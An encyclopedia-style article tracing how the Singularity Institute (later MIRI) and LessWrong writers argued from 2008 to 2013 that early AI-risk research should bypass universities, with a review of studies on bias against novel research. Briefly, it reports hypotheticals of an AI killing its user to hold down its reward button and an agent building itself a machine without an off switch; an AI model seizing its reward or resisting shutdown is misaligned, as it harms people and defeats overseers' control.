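# Distrust of academic incentives in early AI risk research

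## The argument for working outside universities

From about 2008, staff and supporters of the Singularity Institute, a small Californian nonprofit, argued that universities were the wrong place to begin research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. They said universities give jobs and status for work that other academics already know how to judge. Nobody yet knew how to judge work on AI risk, so an academic had little to gain from it and much to lose. They concluded that the research would have to start in a donor-funded institute and in long discussions on mailing lists and blogs. In his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder and main writer, expanded this complaint into a theory of how institutions fail.

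### The Singularity Institute and Friendly AI

Yudkowsky founded the institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the wiki chronology *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated purpose until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", which means the founders intended to build the AI themselves. By 2010 it had the more modest mission of working out the theory of safe self-improving AI and gathering a community of researchers around it. By then it had also moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area and started a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit. In February 2009 Yudkowsky opened LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI, where much of the quarrel over academia took place.

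"Friendly AI" was the institute's name for the problem it wanted to solve. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) applied the term to AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and that may go on to improve far past the human level. Such a system is Friendly if its actions benefit people and do not harm them. Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that relied on the machine having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such safeguards would fail in the long run. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) defined Friendly AI by its motives, which had to be benevolent and "reliably stable under self-improvement".

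The first difficulty with that definition is specifying the right goal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gave the example of an AI that learns to make humans smile and ends up with a goal it can satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The second is keeping the goal fixed while the system rewrites its own code, perhaps a million times, when a single bad change could be catastrophic. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that researchers might manage this by proving what a system aims for, without proving what it will achieve. They pointed out that nobody can tell from inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue whether it will beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones.

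The institute, known since 2013 as MIRI, lists 31 publications from 2001 to 2012. The best known are Yudkowsky's. They include the website reports of 2001 and 2004 and two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), one on AI and the other on the mental biases that distort people's judgement of large risks. In 2010 he added a long manuscript, "Timeless Decision Theory", which treats the person choosing as a computation that may also be running elsewhere, for instance inside the head of someone who predicts the choice. LessWrong's page *Eliezer Yudkowsky* credits it with solving puzzles that the standard theories could not. The list leaves out several years of blog posts, which probably had more readers than everything on it.

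The rest of the list is more conventional than the institute's reputation would suggest. Fourteen of the 31 entries are conference papers, most of them from small meetings on computing and philosophy or on artificial general intelligence. Three are journal articles, all from 2012, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom co-wrote one of them. The institute took a dozen years to publish its first journal article. This could be because journals had no place for such work, because the institute seldom submitted any, or because its staff were busy with other things. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) provides some evidence for the last explanation, as it described a recent shift of focus from "movement-building" to technical research.

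The shift came quickly. In November 2012 the institute held its first research workshop, which lasted a week. MIRI (2013) listed the four participants as Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. In December the institute transferred the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation. It also handed its teaching of reasoning skills to a sister group, the Center for Applied Rationality. In January 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

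### How academic rewards work

Academic incentives are the rewards (jobs, tenure, grants, citations, standing) that depend on how other academics judge a researcher's work. They judge it mostly through peer review. A researcher sends a paper to a journal, and the editor either rejects it at once or passes it to referees, usually two or three people who work on related questions. The referees advise on whether the result is new and correct and whether the journal's readers will care. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes. One round commonly takes months. Computer scientists rely more on conferences, which run a similar process against a fixed deadline.

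Grant applicants have to say in advance what they will do. An applicant to a public funder such as the US National Science Foundation describes a question, a method, some earlier results and what the money will pay for. Outside reviewers grade the proposal, a panel often compares it with competing proposals, and an official decides whether to fund it. An applicant who cannot yet name a method cannot complete a central part of the application.

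A new assistant professor at an American university typically has about six years before the department decides on tenure, a permanent post. The department asks senior people elsewhere for letters about the candidate's publications, and a candidate who fails normally has to leave within a year or so. Tenure is supposed to protect unpopular or slow research, and perhaps it does, but only after a doctorate, often a temporary research post or two, and the trial period itself. Throughout those years, the researcher needs a steady supply of papers that referees will accept. Incremental work, which extends accepted results by accepted methods, suits that timetable because the author can guess early on whether a project will succeed and the referees know how to check it.

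### Fields without a paradigm

A field is pre-paradigmatic when its members do not yet share problems, methods and standards of success. The idea comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, whose examples in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) include the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century. Some experimenters treated attraction and charging by rubbing as the basic facts and repulsion as a side effect. Others gave attraction and repulsion equal rank, and a third group, interested mainly in conduction, pictured electricity as a fluid. All of them did experiments, but one group could ignore a result that another found central. Researchers came to agree after Benjamin Franklin's theory explained the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Kuhn noticed that publishing also changed once a field had a paradigm. Before then, an author has to build the subject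 from its foundations, often in a book for any interested reader, but afterwards a short article for fellow specialists is enough.

*Creating Friendly AI* fits Kuhn's description of the earlier stage rather well. It is nearly as long as a book, starts from first principles, and has a glossary of more than forty pages. Many worthless treatises have the same form, so a referee can't tell from the form whether a treatise has any value.

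### The four premises

The case against academia below is a reconstruction from scattered posts, comments and interviews, since nobody in the institute's circle wrote it as a formal argument. It is more orderly than any of those sources.

1. Academic careers reward work that is incremental, publishable and safe for the researcher's prestige.
2. Problems without established methods cannot yield such work.
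3. AI risk was a problem without established methods.
4. A group outside academia would do better.

Conclusion: early AI risk research should bypass academia.

If premises 1 to 3 are true and researchers mostly follow their rewards, academics will neglect AI risk however important it is. Any advice about how to respond depends on premise 4.

Each premise could be false even if the others are true. One could object to the first that the largest academic prizes go to people who broke with accepted work. One could object to the second that philosophers have built careers on questions with no agreed method, and that a clever researcher can often find a publishable piece of an ill-defined problem. The institute's own writing gives some reason to doubt the third. Yudkowsky and colleagues proposed to model AI risks with game theory, evolutionary analysis, computer security and economics, which all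 had methods and journals already. They also pointed to theoretical "toy systems", such as a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the change to be an improvement. They expected researchers to extend these models "incrementally into less idealized contexts", which is close to how academics normally work.

Premise 4 is the easiest to reject on its own. A person can believe that universities neglect AI risk for the reasons given and still think that a small independent group will do no better. Such a group avoids referees and tenure committees, but it has to please donors and admiring readers, and it may have nobody who is both able and inclined to find its mistakes. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) came near to this position. On its blog, it described the risks and upsides of AI as enormous and regretted that many people laughed the subject off, but it did not consider the institute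 a strong opportunity for a donor. GiveWell took no stand on tenure or journals, so it is an example only of doubting premise 4. Two years later, GiveWell's co-founder, Karnofsky, published a longer critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, conceded in reply that the objections about the institute's past competence were correct.

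The Future of Humanity Institute gives another reason to doubt premise 4. Oxford's philosophy faculty housed the institute from 2005, with Bostrom as director, and it studied human extinction and other large questions, including AI. Such a centre is part of a university, but some of its staff do not have to compete for tenure in the ordinary way. Its existence means that working outside academia was not the only alternative to a standard professorship, though it does not refute premises 1 to 3, which concern ordinary careers.

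The institute itself did not fully follow the conclusion. Yudkowsky and colleagues admitted that they were "too small to carry out all the needed research" and said they wanted to "seed" programmes for others to take up. They hoped that good models of the risks would draw in scientists, graduate students and funding agencies. Graduate students need a thesis that examiners will pass, and agencies need proposals that reviewers can grade. The plan therefore makes sense only if premise 3, like the conclusion, applied just to early research. Outsiders would do the first, formless part of the work, and academics would join once there were methods to apply.

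### Four different complaints

People who distrust academia tend to raise several complaints together. Four recur in the debate over AI risk, and they support different premises.

The first is that academic publishing is slow and costly. A paper takes months to write up and months more to get through review, and then few people outside universities will pay to read it if it is behind a paywall. This slightly supports premise 4, because a group that posts its work online can get comments the same day. It doesn't bear on premises 1 to 3, because routine papers in settled fields face the same delay. It is also the easiest of the four to fix without leaving academia. Mathematicians and physicists had been circulating preprints, free drafts of their papers, for many years before 2008.

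Another complaint about universities concerns credentials. Universities and funders use degrees and affiliations to decide whom to take seriously, and Yudkowsky, who never attended college, had neither. In a later interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he sided with economists who regard college as mostly a positional good, valued chiefly because it places its owner above other people. If able people lack credentials, an outside group can hire them and a university will not, which again supports premise 4. But the complaint is about who gets in and doesn't address what the people already inside choose to study. A credential requirement can also be unfair to one person while sorting most applicants correctly. Working outside universities did not free the institute from worries about standing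 either. It did market research when choosing its new name, and MIRI (2013) reported that researchers "could feel awkward" working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan".

A third complaint is that academia selects for conformity. Older academics choose younger ones at every stage from graduate admission to the tenure vote, and if they prefer people who think as they do, they gradually filter out those who think differently. This supports the part of premise 1 about prestige but not premise 2, because even a thoroughly conformist profession could spend decades on a problem that had no methods if its members all respected the problem.

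Most of the argument rests on the last complaint, which is about the choice of problem. Suppose a researcher is original, has excellent credentials, and privately believes that AI risk is important. If she has six years to produce perhaps a dozen papers, she will probably work on something else, even if nobody rejects, censors or disapproves of her. This follows from premises 1 and 2 together. Free journals and more tolerant hiring committees would not change the outcome, but longer contracts or money set aside for the subject might.

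None of the four complaints supports premise 3. Whether AI risk research lacked methods in 2008 depends on the state of decision theory, computer security and AI research at the time. Someone could agree with all four complaints and still think a competent theorist had plenty to start from.

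## What the institute's circle said about academia, 2008 to 2013

People around the institute usually complained about academia in reply to somebody, in a blog post or a comment, and their complaints varied. Yudkowsky's first complaints were about credentials. In 2011 and 2012 the discussion was mostly about whether publishing in journals was worth the effort. How academics choose their problems came up at length only in 2013, in a private meeting with outside critics.

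### Doctorates and the Drexler case

People who disliked Yudkowsky's ideas about superintelligence often pointed out that he had no doctorate, and others advised him to get one. His December 2008 post *Is That Your True Rejection?* argued that a doctorate would not change the critics' minds. He thought that most of them rejected Friendly AI at once because it reminded them of science fiction or a doomsday cult, and that they looked for a reason only when asked, when his missing degree was easy to find. By "true rejection" he meant whatever caused that initial rejection, whether or not it was a good reason.

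He noted that nobody asked for a doctorate when he wrote about human reasoning, although he had no degree in that either. He expected that if he got one, people would tell him that doctorates are common and that he should come back with tenure at a major university. He guessed that credentials alone begin to outweigh a stranger's first impression at about the level of a Nobel Prize. One commenter instead explained the difference between the two subjects by saying that readers take writing about rationality as advice and have never expected people who give advice to hold a doctorate.

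Yudkowsky's evidence was the career of Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of building machines atom by atom. Critics told Drexler to supply technical details or come back with a doctorate. He spent six years working out the details, took a doctorate under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and wrote the book *Nanosystems*. As far as Yudkowsky had heard, none of the critics who had asked for a doctorate then changed their minds.

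This is weak evidence. Yudkowsky reported that he had not heard of any critics who had changed their minds, not that he had asked them. The story also leaves out chemists and physicists who had never said anything about Drexler, some of whom a doctorate and a technical book might have won over. And one case can't show how Drexler would have fared without the degree.

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post explained the chemists' indifference differently. *Nanosystems* used computational models to show that certain structures were possible, but it did not address how to synthesise them, which is what a chemist would ask. If so, Yudkowsky was right that the degree was never the real issue, but the chemists had a serious technical objection, and the case doesn't show that experts will ignore a strange idea however well somebody works it out.

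The economist Robin Hanson, whose blog Yudkowsky was then writing for, also disagreed. He said a person can have several objections that add up, and that it can be reasonable to give some weight to a doctorate, or to a good review from people with doctorates. He advised Yudkowsky to care less about average readers and more about experts who could build on his work.

Yudkowsky was willing to take a doctorate on certain terms. In a postscript to the original post, missing from the later edited version, he offered to write a thesis in analytic philosophy if a professor would let him simply write it and defend it. The subject would be Newcomb-like problems, puzzles in which somebody has predicted a choice before the chooser makes it. In his reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky said he would accept a degree on what he called the old terms, as proof of an original contribution and of mastery of a field,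 but did not want one that merely showed he had "spent X number of years in a building". When he repeated the offer elsewhere, a reader told him that some universities, mostly British, give doctorates for research alone, but would probably not admit someone without a first degree or some very impressive substitute.

His complaint was about credentials and admission rules, not that universities would have refused the topic, since philosophers had been publishing on Newcomb's problem for decades. He also told Hanson that the theory would be hard to write up and that he might never do it unless it could earn him a doctorate. An academic reward might therefore have led him to write up some of the institute's more important work sooner, though he wrote the long manuscript of 2010 without one.

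In a later LessWrong thread, after he had posted an outline of the theory, he made the same complaint about publications that he had made about degrees. He wrote that critics had first told him to show that he could invent something new, and once he had, they told him to publish it in a journal. He expected them to ask next which prominent scholars supported him, and finally whether the whole field agreed. The only part of this he liked was working something out.

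He was predicting the last two demands, as he had not yet published the theory in a journal. The sequence is less arbitrary than he made it sound, because each step requires a little more checking by people other than the author. One of the readers he credited with understanding the theory made roughly this point in reply. That reader said the outline gave an intuitive grasp of the theory and some ideas for research, but not enough detail for anyone to look for flaws, which the reader thought a scientific publication should provide.

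### For and against journals

Luke Muehlhauser changed his mind about journals twice in little more than a year. Early in 2011, before he became the institute's director, he posted an argument for publishing in mainstream cognitive science journals and an outline of how to do it. By April he had posted the opposite case, *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. He now thought that articles on websites had attracted more attention and done more good than journal articles, which took a lot of time, money and expertise and had to get past biased reviewers and an aversion to novelty. He also thought it was easier to work with established academics and influence them, as his colleague Carl Shulman was doing.

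Only the remark about novelty concerns what academics reward. The rest is about cost and reach. Muehlhauser gave each reason about a sentence, and when a reader asked whether a full argument would follow, he said he probably wouldn't take the time.

Most of the readers who replied favoured publishing. One had just read a Rutgers philosophy dissertation that named *Creating Friendly AI*, an unrefereed web document, as an inspiration alongside works by John Stuart Mill and John Rawls. That reader still wanted the institute to use mainstream venues. Another said that referees' criticisms usually make a paper much better and that passing review helps readers outside the specialty decide how far to trust it.

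Several people in the circle argued about Grigori Perelman, the mathematician who posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online instead of sending it to a journal. Someone asked whether anyone would have noticed the proof if he had been unknown. The question matters for the institute because posting work online avoids journal delays but may do little for an author whom specialists have no other reason to read.

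In June 2012 Alyssa Vance, a LessWrong contributor, posted eleven reasons why academic papers are a terrible place to discuss Friendly AI. She acknowledged that there might be good reasons to publish, such as prestige or promises to funders, but argued that papers are a poor way for people to read, criticise and build on one another's ideas.

Four of her reasons concern how slow and expensive academic publishing is. She contrasted the delays of journals with Karnofsky's long critique of the institute, which Yudkowsky answered with a long document of his own in about three weeks. Journals commonly charged outsiders $30 or more per article, and a serious project might need hundreds of articles. Few people read papers from outside their field, and it is hard to persuade others to start.

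Vance also doubted that papers persuade people. She could not think of one that had convinced her of an informal philosophical argument, and she said that papers, unlike books, give their authors no standing with the wider public. The main ideas about Friendly AI had come from conversations and mailing lists. Of the institute's directors and staff, only Anna Salamon had an academic background, and she had left a doctoral programme to join. Vance concluded that the institute should keep recruiting as it always had. But the institute had published almost nothing in journals, so it could hardly have recruited many people through them.

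Two more of Vance's reasons concern the format of papers and the refereeing. A paper gives its conclusion in the abstract and then defends it, which she thought encouraged authors to argue for a position they had already settled on. Several researchers replied that authors write the abstract last. She also complained that referees reject many good papers and miss obvious errors. In most journals, referees can see who the author is, and she said they favour people from prestigious universities, which repeats the earlier complaint about credentials.

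Only one of the eleven reasons is about conformity. Vance wrote that few academics get the protection of tenure, that universities weed out many candidates to make sure no fools get it, and that anyone who leaves the single narrow track is out of the running. She concluded that an idea as far from the mainstream as the Singularity would make little progress in academia. She cited the physicist Lee Smolin's book about string theory, *The Trouble with Physics*, and a well-known letter in which the chemist Erick Carreira told a junior researcher to work evenings and weekends. The letter is better evidence that academics select for long hours than for orthodox opinions.

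A reader with a doctorate in experimental psychology accepted that academia filters out strange ideas but called this more a feature than a bug. The reader argued that funders support ideas that are new but recognisable and reject those far outside the mainstream because real crackpots exist. On this view, Vance had described the filter correctly, and the open question was how many good ideas it removes along with the bad.

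Muehlhauser, now the institute's director, replied that he no longer agreed with either of his posts from 2011. He accepted the claim about discussion in Vance's title, saying that nearly all work on Friendly AI took place in conversation, by email and on forums, and that nobody waited for a paper before taking the next step. The day before, he had talked for three hours with Yudkowsky, Salamon and Paul Christiano, and he thought they had covered more than a 20-page paper could because they shared so much unwritten background.

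He wanted papers for other purposes. Some of the people he most wanted to reach were busy scientists, who use peer review to decide what to read. A paper would also show that the institute could do serious research, and save explaining the same thing to every interested newcomer. Most importantly, writing one made him define his terms and connect his claims to earlier work. By contrast, he said, readers of a long online debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky could interpret every other paragraph in five ways and had no references to check. He did not list original research among these purposes, though he said it sometimes happened.

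Muehlhauser was not worried about conformity, since plenty of journals would take the institute's kind of paper. Vance answered that an author can always find some journal. She was concerned that academic publishing limits what people can say, makes them say it awkwardly, and is a poor way to find recruits. Muehlhauser cited Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny as recruits who had both become interested in existential risk through Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste". He said he had other examples he was not free to share. Vance linked to Yudkowsky's 2008 post and suspected that most academics who dismissed the institute for lack of peer review would not take it seriously anyway, but neither she nor Muehlhauser had data on how many academics would have listened.

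### How academics choose problems

Yudkowsky had discussed which problems people should work on when he filmed answers to readers' questions in the winter of 2009–10. A LessWrong member, MikeGR (2010), posted the videos in *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. One questioner recalled a Singularity Summit panel where the investor Peter Thiel had wished that everyone working on string theory would move to AI or ageing, and nobody had objected. The questioner asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that intelligent people should do nothing except work on the Singularity or earn money to pay for it. According to one viewer's summary, he replied that smart people should be working on AI and not on string theory. In that summary, he judged AI the more important problem but did not explain why physicists choose string theory.

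The fullest discussion took place in October 2013 (transcript in MIRI, 2014). Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky of GiveWell, the machine learning doctoral student Jacob Steinhardt, and the scientist Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The three visitors thought the institute should put more effort into winning over academics who worked on AI.

As a point of agreement, Karnofsky told Yudkowsky he thought academics attack a problem brilliantly once they have one, "but they pick problems somewhat randomly". In his view, they lacked the skill of cause neutrality, the effective altruism movement's term for choosing what to work on by how much good it would do, regardless of existing attachments. Yudkowsky agreed that this was part of the answer and said there were about five other things like it.

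The complaint that academics never ask which subject matters most differs from the complaint that careers steer their choice of problem. If academics chose at random, a few would work on AI risk by chance, and incentives would not explain why the others didn't. Longer contracts or earmarked grants would help academics who avoid a subject for fear of losing their jobs, but not those who have never asked which subject matters most. Yudkowsky thought that cause neutrality was hard to teach. Karnofsky answered that nobody needed to teach it, because academics could come to work on Friendly AI for other reasons and would then do it well.

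When pressed to name another missing skill, Yudkowsky said that people who propose designs for a Friendly AI don't ask how the design could fail. He gave the example of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. He said people study it without noticing that such an agent would kill its user to hold down its own reward button. He expected no academic progress on Friendly AI, partly because he didn't expect academics to attack their own theories, though he said he didn't know why they wouldn't.

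Yudkowsky's own example counts against his claim that academics lack the skill of criticising their own ideas. He held up computer security researchers as people who do this properly, and he described their field as an academic discipline that trains the habit into everyone. Steinhardt said his adviser shouted at him for not criticising his own ideas enough. When Karnofsky remarked that a field can be self-critical even if its members are not, Yudkowsky agreed that academics have an incentive to criticise one another's theories. Karnofsky thought people said careless things about Friendly AI because they did not take it seriously, and that this would change once the subject had some standing. Amodei thought the argument was circular, because Yudkowsky's only evidence that academics lacked the skill came from Friendly AI, where almost none of them had tried to use it.

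In late 2013 Yudkowsky, the institute's main writer, said he had become neutral about why civilisation handles problems like AI risk badly. He said he would have had a theory six years earlier, but he now trusted the observation more than any explanation of it. He was therefore not claiming that academic incentives explained the neglect of AI risk. *Inadequate Equilibria*, which he published four years later, does offer a theory of that kind.

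The Drexler case also came up again. Drexler had co-founded the Foresight Institute to promote nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky said much of his strategy rested on the lesson that Foresight had tried to engage academics and failed. In 2008 he had used the case to argue that a doctorate would not silence critics. Now he was using it to support the much larger claim that courting academics does not work. Amodei thought Foresight was wrong about the technology. Computers give off heat when they erase information, which he thought made Foresight's tiny computers much less of a concern. Yudkowsky replied that Foresight had an answer in reversible computing, which avoids the erasing, but Amodei had looked at that work and found it unconvincing. Like the commenter of 2008, he doubted the technical content, but he did not say why Foresight had failed with academics, and the meeting moved on.

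The group also discussed how to get other researchers involved. MIRI had been promoting the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty in logic that arises when a program tries to prove that it can trust a successor that reasons by the same rules. Yudkowsky said he had never thought it a major barrier to building a safe AI. He valued it because it was "crisp and mathy", and he had found it extremely hard to separate out anything that other people could work on. He usually expected to have to solve about 80 percent of a problem before somebody else would do the rest. Steinhardt agreed that partly solving a problem would attract more people than writing about why it was important. He thought many academics would accept if MIRI did most of the work and offered them "a free paper" for finishing it. Amodei thought that a clear argument for why the problem mattered would be enough.

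Steinhardt, like academia's critics, assumed that academics work on what they can publish, but he drew a more hopeful conclusion. If a ready-made paper can draw people into an obscure subject, an outside group can use academic rewards for its own ends.

The last part of the meeting showed how hard the preparation was. Yudkowsky wanted a design for an agent that pursues a goal but has no reason to remove its own shutdown button. Steinhardt suggested a program that stops whenever it reads a one on its input. Yudkowsky objected that this program merely runs on a machine with an off switch, and that an intelligent agent would build itself a new machine without one. After several more attempts, Steinhardt said that the interesting version depended on solving other problems first. Yudkowsky suspected that Steinhardt's real objection was that the problem was still too vague.

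Even so, neither Muehlhauser nor Yudkowsky thought he had given up on universities. Muehlhauser told the visitors that he saw engaging academics as a large part of his daily work, and that he got much further with them on technical questions than on strategy. Yudkowsky pointed out that he had just given a lecture at MIT. By the end of the conversation, Karnofsky was asking which academics to approach, how to approach them, and whether it was safe to work on the problem openly.

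### Costs, incentives and secrecy

Most of this record is about credentials and the burden of publishing. The case against academia depends mostly on the complaint about which problems academics choose, but that complaint comes up mainly in passing.

Vance told Muehlhauser she had heard of a graduate student who spent hundreds of hours over a year getting one paper published, and asked why academics don't go to another journal. He replied that their careers depend on pleasing their advisers or getting into particular journals. The institute's researchers had no such need, so they could withdraw a paper if a journal asked for thirty hours of pointless revisions. This is an advantage of working outside academia, though it concerns how people publish and not what they study.

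Yudkowsky said that earlier decision theorists had attached Greek letters to ideas they had not really made precise, in order to look rigorous, and had then failed to see how much work remained. In his view, the search for status had damaged the research.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 post, a doctoral student in computer vision described how academic work left little time for a researcher's own questions. The student had ideas about the theory of vision but spent most days programming tools for a group of sociologists, because the work made the adviser look good to collaborators. The student wrote that in the first years of a doctorate, about 80 percent of the time goes to general work for the research group. Another commenter, who had been through a failed doctorate and then a better one, said that this was not how things should be and recommended switching advisers.

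Secrecy was a reason for staying out of journals separate from the four complaints. A viewer of the videos that MikeGR posted quoted Yudkowsky as saying that most of his real progress was on things he would "rather not talk about". In 2013 Muehlhauser told MIRI's visitors that the deeper disagreement might be about whether researchers could safely tackle most of the problem in public. He worried that somebody would use knowledge about Friendly AI to build an AI that was not friendly. If that worry is sound, reforming journals and tenure would not help, because the most important results should not be published. But secret work gets no outside criticism, and Muehlhauser had admitted to Vance that work the institute could never describe did little to convince people that it could do research.

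The circle never settled on a policy about academic papers. By 2012 Muehlhauser, who was responsible for the institute's reputation, was its strongest advocate of writing them. He also told Vance that Yudkowsky, who had most of the ideas, found them very difficult to write.

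## Whether academic careers reward safe work

A deadline and a required number of papers can be enough to push a department's young researchers towards safe work, even if everybody in the department admires ambitious research.

### A tenure decision in invented numbers

Suppose a new assistant professor has six years and needs four papers to get tenure. She can finish one safe project a year, and each has a 90 percent chance of producing a paper, so she has about a 98 percent chance of getting at least four. She could instead attempt two ambitious projects, each of which takes three years and has a 10 percent chance of success. One success would impress the department enough to secure tenure. The chance that both fail is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, so she has a 19 percent chance of keeping her job.

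Suppose that a safe paper is worth one unit to society and an ambitious success is worth 100. Six safe projects have an expected value of 6 × 0.9 × 1, or 5.4. Two ambitious ones have an expected value of 2 × 0.1 × 100, or 20. The ambitious plan will probably end her career, even though its expected value to society is almost four times as high.

A compromise is even worse for her. If she spends three years on safe projects and three on an ambitious one, she can't reach four papers with the safe projects alone, so she gets tenure only if the ambitious project succeeds.

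| Plan for the six years | Chance of tenure | Expected social value |
|---|---|---|
| Six safe projects | 98% | 5.4 |
| Two ambitious projects | 19% | 20 |
| Three safe projects and one ambitious project | 10% | 12.7 |

Her chances of tenure would stay the same even if an ambitious success were worth 1,000 units instead of 100, because the department counts papers, not social value. To match the safe plan, each ambitious project would need about an 87 percent chance of success, and a project that likely to succeed is not very ambitious. Economists have a general theory of this problem: when an institution rewards the output it can measure, people put less effort into whatever it can't. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), a paper on AI research and peer review, applies this theory to science.

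The university could bear the risk more easily than she can. If ten assistant professors each tried two ambitious projects, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one of the twenty succeeded. But under the same tenure rule, the university would dismiss eight of them on average.

Once a researcher has tenure, she keeps her job whether she chooses safe or ambitious projects. If she cares at all about the social value of her work, she now has a reason to switch to ambitious ones. She may still hesitate because grants and promotion depend on recent papers, her doctoral students need papers of their own to get jobs, and she has spent six years getting good at safe projects.

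The example's result follows from the numbers chosen for it. Whether real academic careers reward safe work depends on how much more often ambitious projects fail, how much academics reward the ones that succeed, and whether the reward comes before the tenure vote.

### How academics reward novel papers

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, tried to measure how often scientists take risks. They used about 6.5 million abstracts from biomedicine and chemistry, each indexed with at least two chemicals. They counted two chemicals appearing in the same article as a link and checked whether an earlier article had already made it. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8 percent of the links repeated known ones, 12.4 percent joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8 percent involved a chemical new to the literature. These shares hardly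 changed over the period, although the ratio of unexplored links to known ones grew from 22 to 188.

The count probably makes scientists look more cautious than they are. Even a bold article mentions many familiar pairs of chemicals, and most of the unexplored pairs are presumably not worth exploring. Failed projects usually produce no article, so scientists may attempt more risky work than they publish.

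Among published articles, novel ones were cited more. Articles that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, those with a new link 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. Foster and colleagues then calculated how often a risky project would have to succeed to be worthwhile for somebody who cared only about citations. A project with a new chemical would have to be published at least 65 percent as often as a routine one, and a project with a new link at least 76 percent as often. If routine projects succeed 90 percent of the time, as in the example above, a project with a new chemical needs a success rate of about 58 percent. Foster and colleagues thought that real risky projects succeed less often than this, and concluded that citations do not make up for the risk. Their conclusion is plausible, but it rests on judgement because they could not observe the failed projects.

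They also asked why anybody takes such risks. They found that articles by the winners of 137 scientific prizes introduced new chemicals and new links more often than the typical article did. They think the best explanation is that scientists occasionally gamble on exceptional recognition. If so, academia does reward risky work, but with prizes that few people win, and an assistant professor can't count on one before her tenure vote.

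The delay before novel work is recognised may matter as much as its odds of success. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, counted a paper as novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to more difficult combinations. About 11 percent of papers were novel by this measure, according to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulated the paper. A Social Science Space post about the same research reports that the most novel papers eventually had 40 percent higher odds than comparable papers of reaching the top 1 percent by citations.

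But recognition came slowly. LSE's *Bias against novelty in science* (2016), a blog summary of the findings, reports that moderately novel papers were more likely than others to be top cited only when the researchers counted citations over at least nine years. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with an 18 percent lower impact factor. Hiring committees often use impact factor, the average number of citations to a journal's recent papers, as a quick guide to quality. A committee that decides after six years would therefore see the less prestigious journal but not yet most of the citations.

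This comes close to supporting premise 1, but the lower impact factor has more than one possible explanation. The leading journals may reject novel papers, or authors may prefer a specialist journal and never submit to the leading ones. Telling these apart requires data on what authors submitted as well as what journals published.

### Journals, grants and longer funding

In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) analysed 20,538 submissions to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* from 2013 to 2018, and 6,785 submissions to 47 physics journals in 2018. They too measured novelty by unusual pairs of journals in the reference list, and they measured conventionality by how common the typical pair was. A paper that cites mostly standard combinations and a few odd ones can score high on both.

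The journals accepted 32 percent of submissions. They accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional fifth. Referees disagreed no more about novel papers than about others. The editors of *Cell* liked novelty more than the referees did. Among papers that referees had rated equally, the editors accepted the most novel fifth 18.1 points more often than the least novel fifth.

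If "safe" means "not novel", these results contradict premise 1, at least for journals. However, the researchers mostly needed a published version of a paper to measure its novelty, so they had to leave out many papers that no journal ever accepted. They were missing about half of the submissions that *Cell* rejected, and they could use only 6,785 of 44,350 physics submissions. The strangest papers are probably overrepresented among the missing ones. Teplitskiy and colleagues did find the same pattern in a smaller set of *Cell* submissions for which they had the original manuscripts. But no set of submissions includes the papers that researchers never wrote because they expected a rejection.

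Grant reviewers seem less welcoming. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a real competition for small grants at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers to judge 150 proposals for research on hormone-related diseases. Each researcher scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, which gave 2,130 scores. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's names, so an applicant's reputation could not easily affect the score.

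The researchers measured novelty by how many pairs of a proposal's subject keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. In the 689 scores for which they had full background data, the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points below the least novel one, other things being equal. Nearly all of the penalty applied to the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

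Boudreau and colleagues could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was, so they could not rule out that the most novel proposals really were less promising. They had firmer evidence that judges gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own research, with a gap of about one point between the closest and the most distant, so the judges were not simply favouring their own specialty. The researchers suggested that experts notice more of the flaws in work they know well and misread very unfamiliar work because they interpret it through what they already know.

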